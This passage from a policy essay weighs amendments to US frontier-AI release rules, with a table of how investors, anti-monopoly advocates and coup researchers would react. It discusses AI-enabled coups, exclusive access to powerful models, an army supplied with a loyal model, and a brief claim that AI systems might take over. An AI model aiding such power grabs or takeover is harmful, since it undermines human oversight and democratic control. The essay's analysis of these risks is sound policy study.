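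A researcher who studies coups would notice that the clause covers only release. If the Secretary blocked a model, the lab's executives would still have it, and the officials who tested it might too. The order could therefore create the exclusive access that Forethought fears. A president could also offer to approve a model if the lab supplied the army with a version loyal to him. Secrecy would make such a bargain harder to discover, and the June order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government reviews. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics.

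Civil-liberties advocates might also object on free-speech grounds. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the possibility that an administration could hold back a model until its answers were politically acceptable. Congress could reduce this danger by forbidding the Secretary to consider the political slant of a model's answers.

The table shows how the three main critics would probably react to some amendments, judging from what each group has published.

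| Amendment | Investor | Anti-monopoly advocate | Coup researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies below a revenue threshold | Supports it | Accepts it, since the largest companies remain covered | Accepts it, since the leading labs remain covered |
| Let the developer release the model if the Secretary has not decided within 30 days | Supports it strongly | Has little reason to object | Fears that officials could favour a lab by letting the deadline pass |
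| Judge a model by how much danger it adds to models that people can already download | Supports it, because some open models could pass | Supports it if it helps new competitors | Accepts it for most abilities |
| Forbid exclusive early access for chosen companies | Supports it for start-ups, but may oppose it for a company that expects to be chosen | Supports it strongly | Supports it if auditors and legislators keep their access |
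| Require written reasons, an expiry date and court review | Supports it | Supports it | Supports it strongly |
| Let the Secretary restrict the lab's own use of a blocked model | Opposes it | Supports it | Supports it only if a court and both parties in Congress can supervise the Secretary |

Written reasons, expiry dates and court review would at least partly satisfy all three critics, and the FRONTIER Act already contains versions of them. Review should be quick, and an order could take effect while the court considers it, so that a dangerous model does not spread in the meantime.

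The amendment on a lab's own use would divide the critics most. Investors who share Zuckerberg's fear that a lab will keep a powerful model for itself have a good reason to want some limit on internal use, even if officials must enforce it. If an investor would reject the clause however carefully Congress limited the Secretary, that investor objects to the power to stop a release, not just to the concentration of power.

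### Whether fine distinctions survive politics

Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its own power, even when its members have good motives. He thought the rest of the world resists anything that looks like an attempt to gain power, and gave the open-source AI movement as one example of this resistance. If he is right, a careful account of which powers safety researchers oppose won't reassure people who already see them as power-seeking. Most voters will also never read an amendment about expiry dates. Leicht made a related point in the subtitle of an April 2026 essay, "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

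Caveats are especially easy to lose when a paper is quoted. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* argues that people should worry about a single project developing advanced AI first, but not necessarily that they should try to stop it. It acknowledges that decentralised development might make it harder to maintain high safety standards, and describes itself as deliberately one-sided. Quoting only the warning, even accurately, would misrepresent the author's view.

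Distinctions are easier to preserve in legislation, because legislators vote on a particular text and courts have to apply its words. California narrowed SB 53 to large developers before passing it, and New York replaced a cost test with a revenue threshold. Both changes would be hard to convey in a slogan, but each affected which companies had to comply. Researchers may still persuade a committee to change a definition even when they can't control how a newspaper summarises their essays.

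Even that influence can disappear in a crisis. Leicht told ChinaTalk that AI policy often follows an unexpected shock and depends on which officials happen to get involved. An administration that had promised to leave AI alone intervened dramatically once Mythos frightened it. Researchers can prepare by drafting limits on official power, but frightened officials may ignore those limits.

### The opposite error

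A researcher who tries too hard not to help the investors may end up helping people who want to centralise AI. Howard warned in 2023 that the effects of regulating AI development might be impossible to undo. *The Alignment Trap* argues that some safety measures meant to keep AI under human control could enable dangerous concentrations of human power. One reader replied that spreading power among many AI systems would not prevent those systems from taking over. This is a good reason not to treat decentralisation as a complete answer, but it doesn't remove the danger of a government or company with obedient AI.

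Judging which error is worse would require an estimate of how much each kind of warning changes the law, and nobody has produced a convincing one. Irreversibility does not settle the question, since nobody can recall published weights either. Davidson's 10% estimate does not settle it because it combines coups by company executives with coups by heads of state.

The record so far gives more reason to worry about centralisation by governments. In 2026 American officials suspended one company's models and delayed another's with little public explanation, while no coup researcher's warning has clearly helped to defeat a safety bill. But the Commerce Department relied on export-control law to act against Fable 5. Safety researchers did not give it that power, and it would have had it even if no state had passed a safety law.

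If Congress does nothing, officials keep the powers they have already used, with few rules about when to use them. This weakens the claim that people who fear government control should oppose all legislation on frontier AI. It is also why Leicht wants Congress to pass a law before the next emergency. He cites the Patriot Act as a warning. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and it gave the executive broad new surveillance powers.
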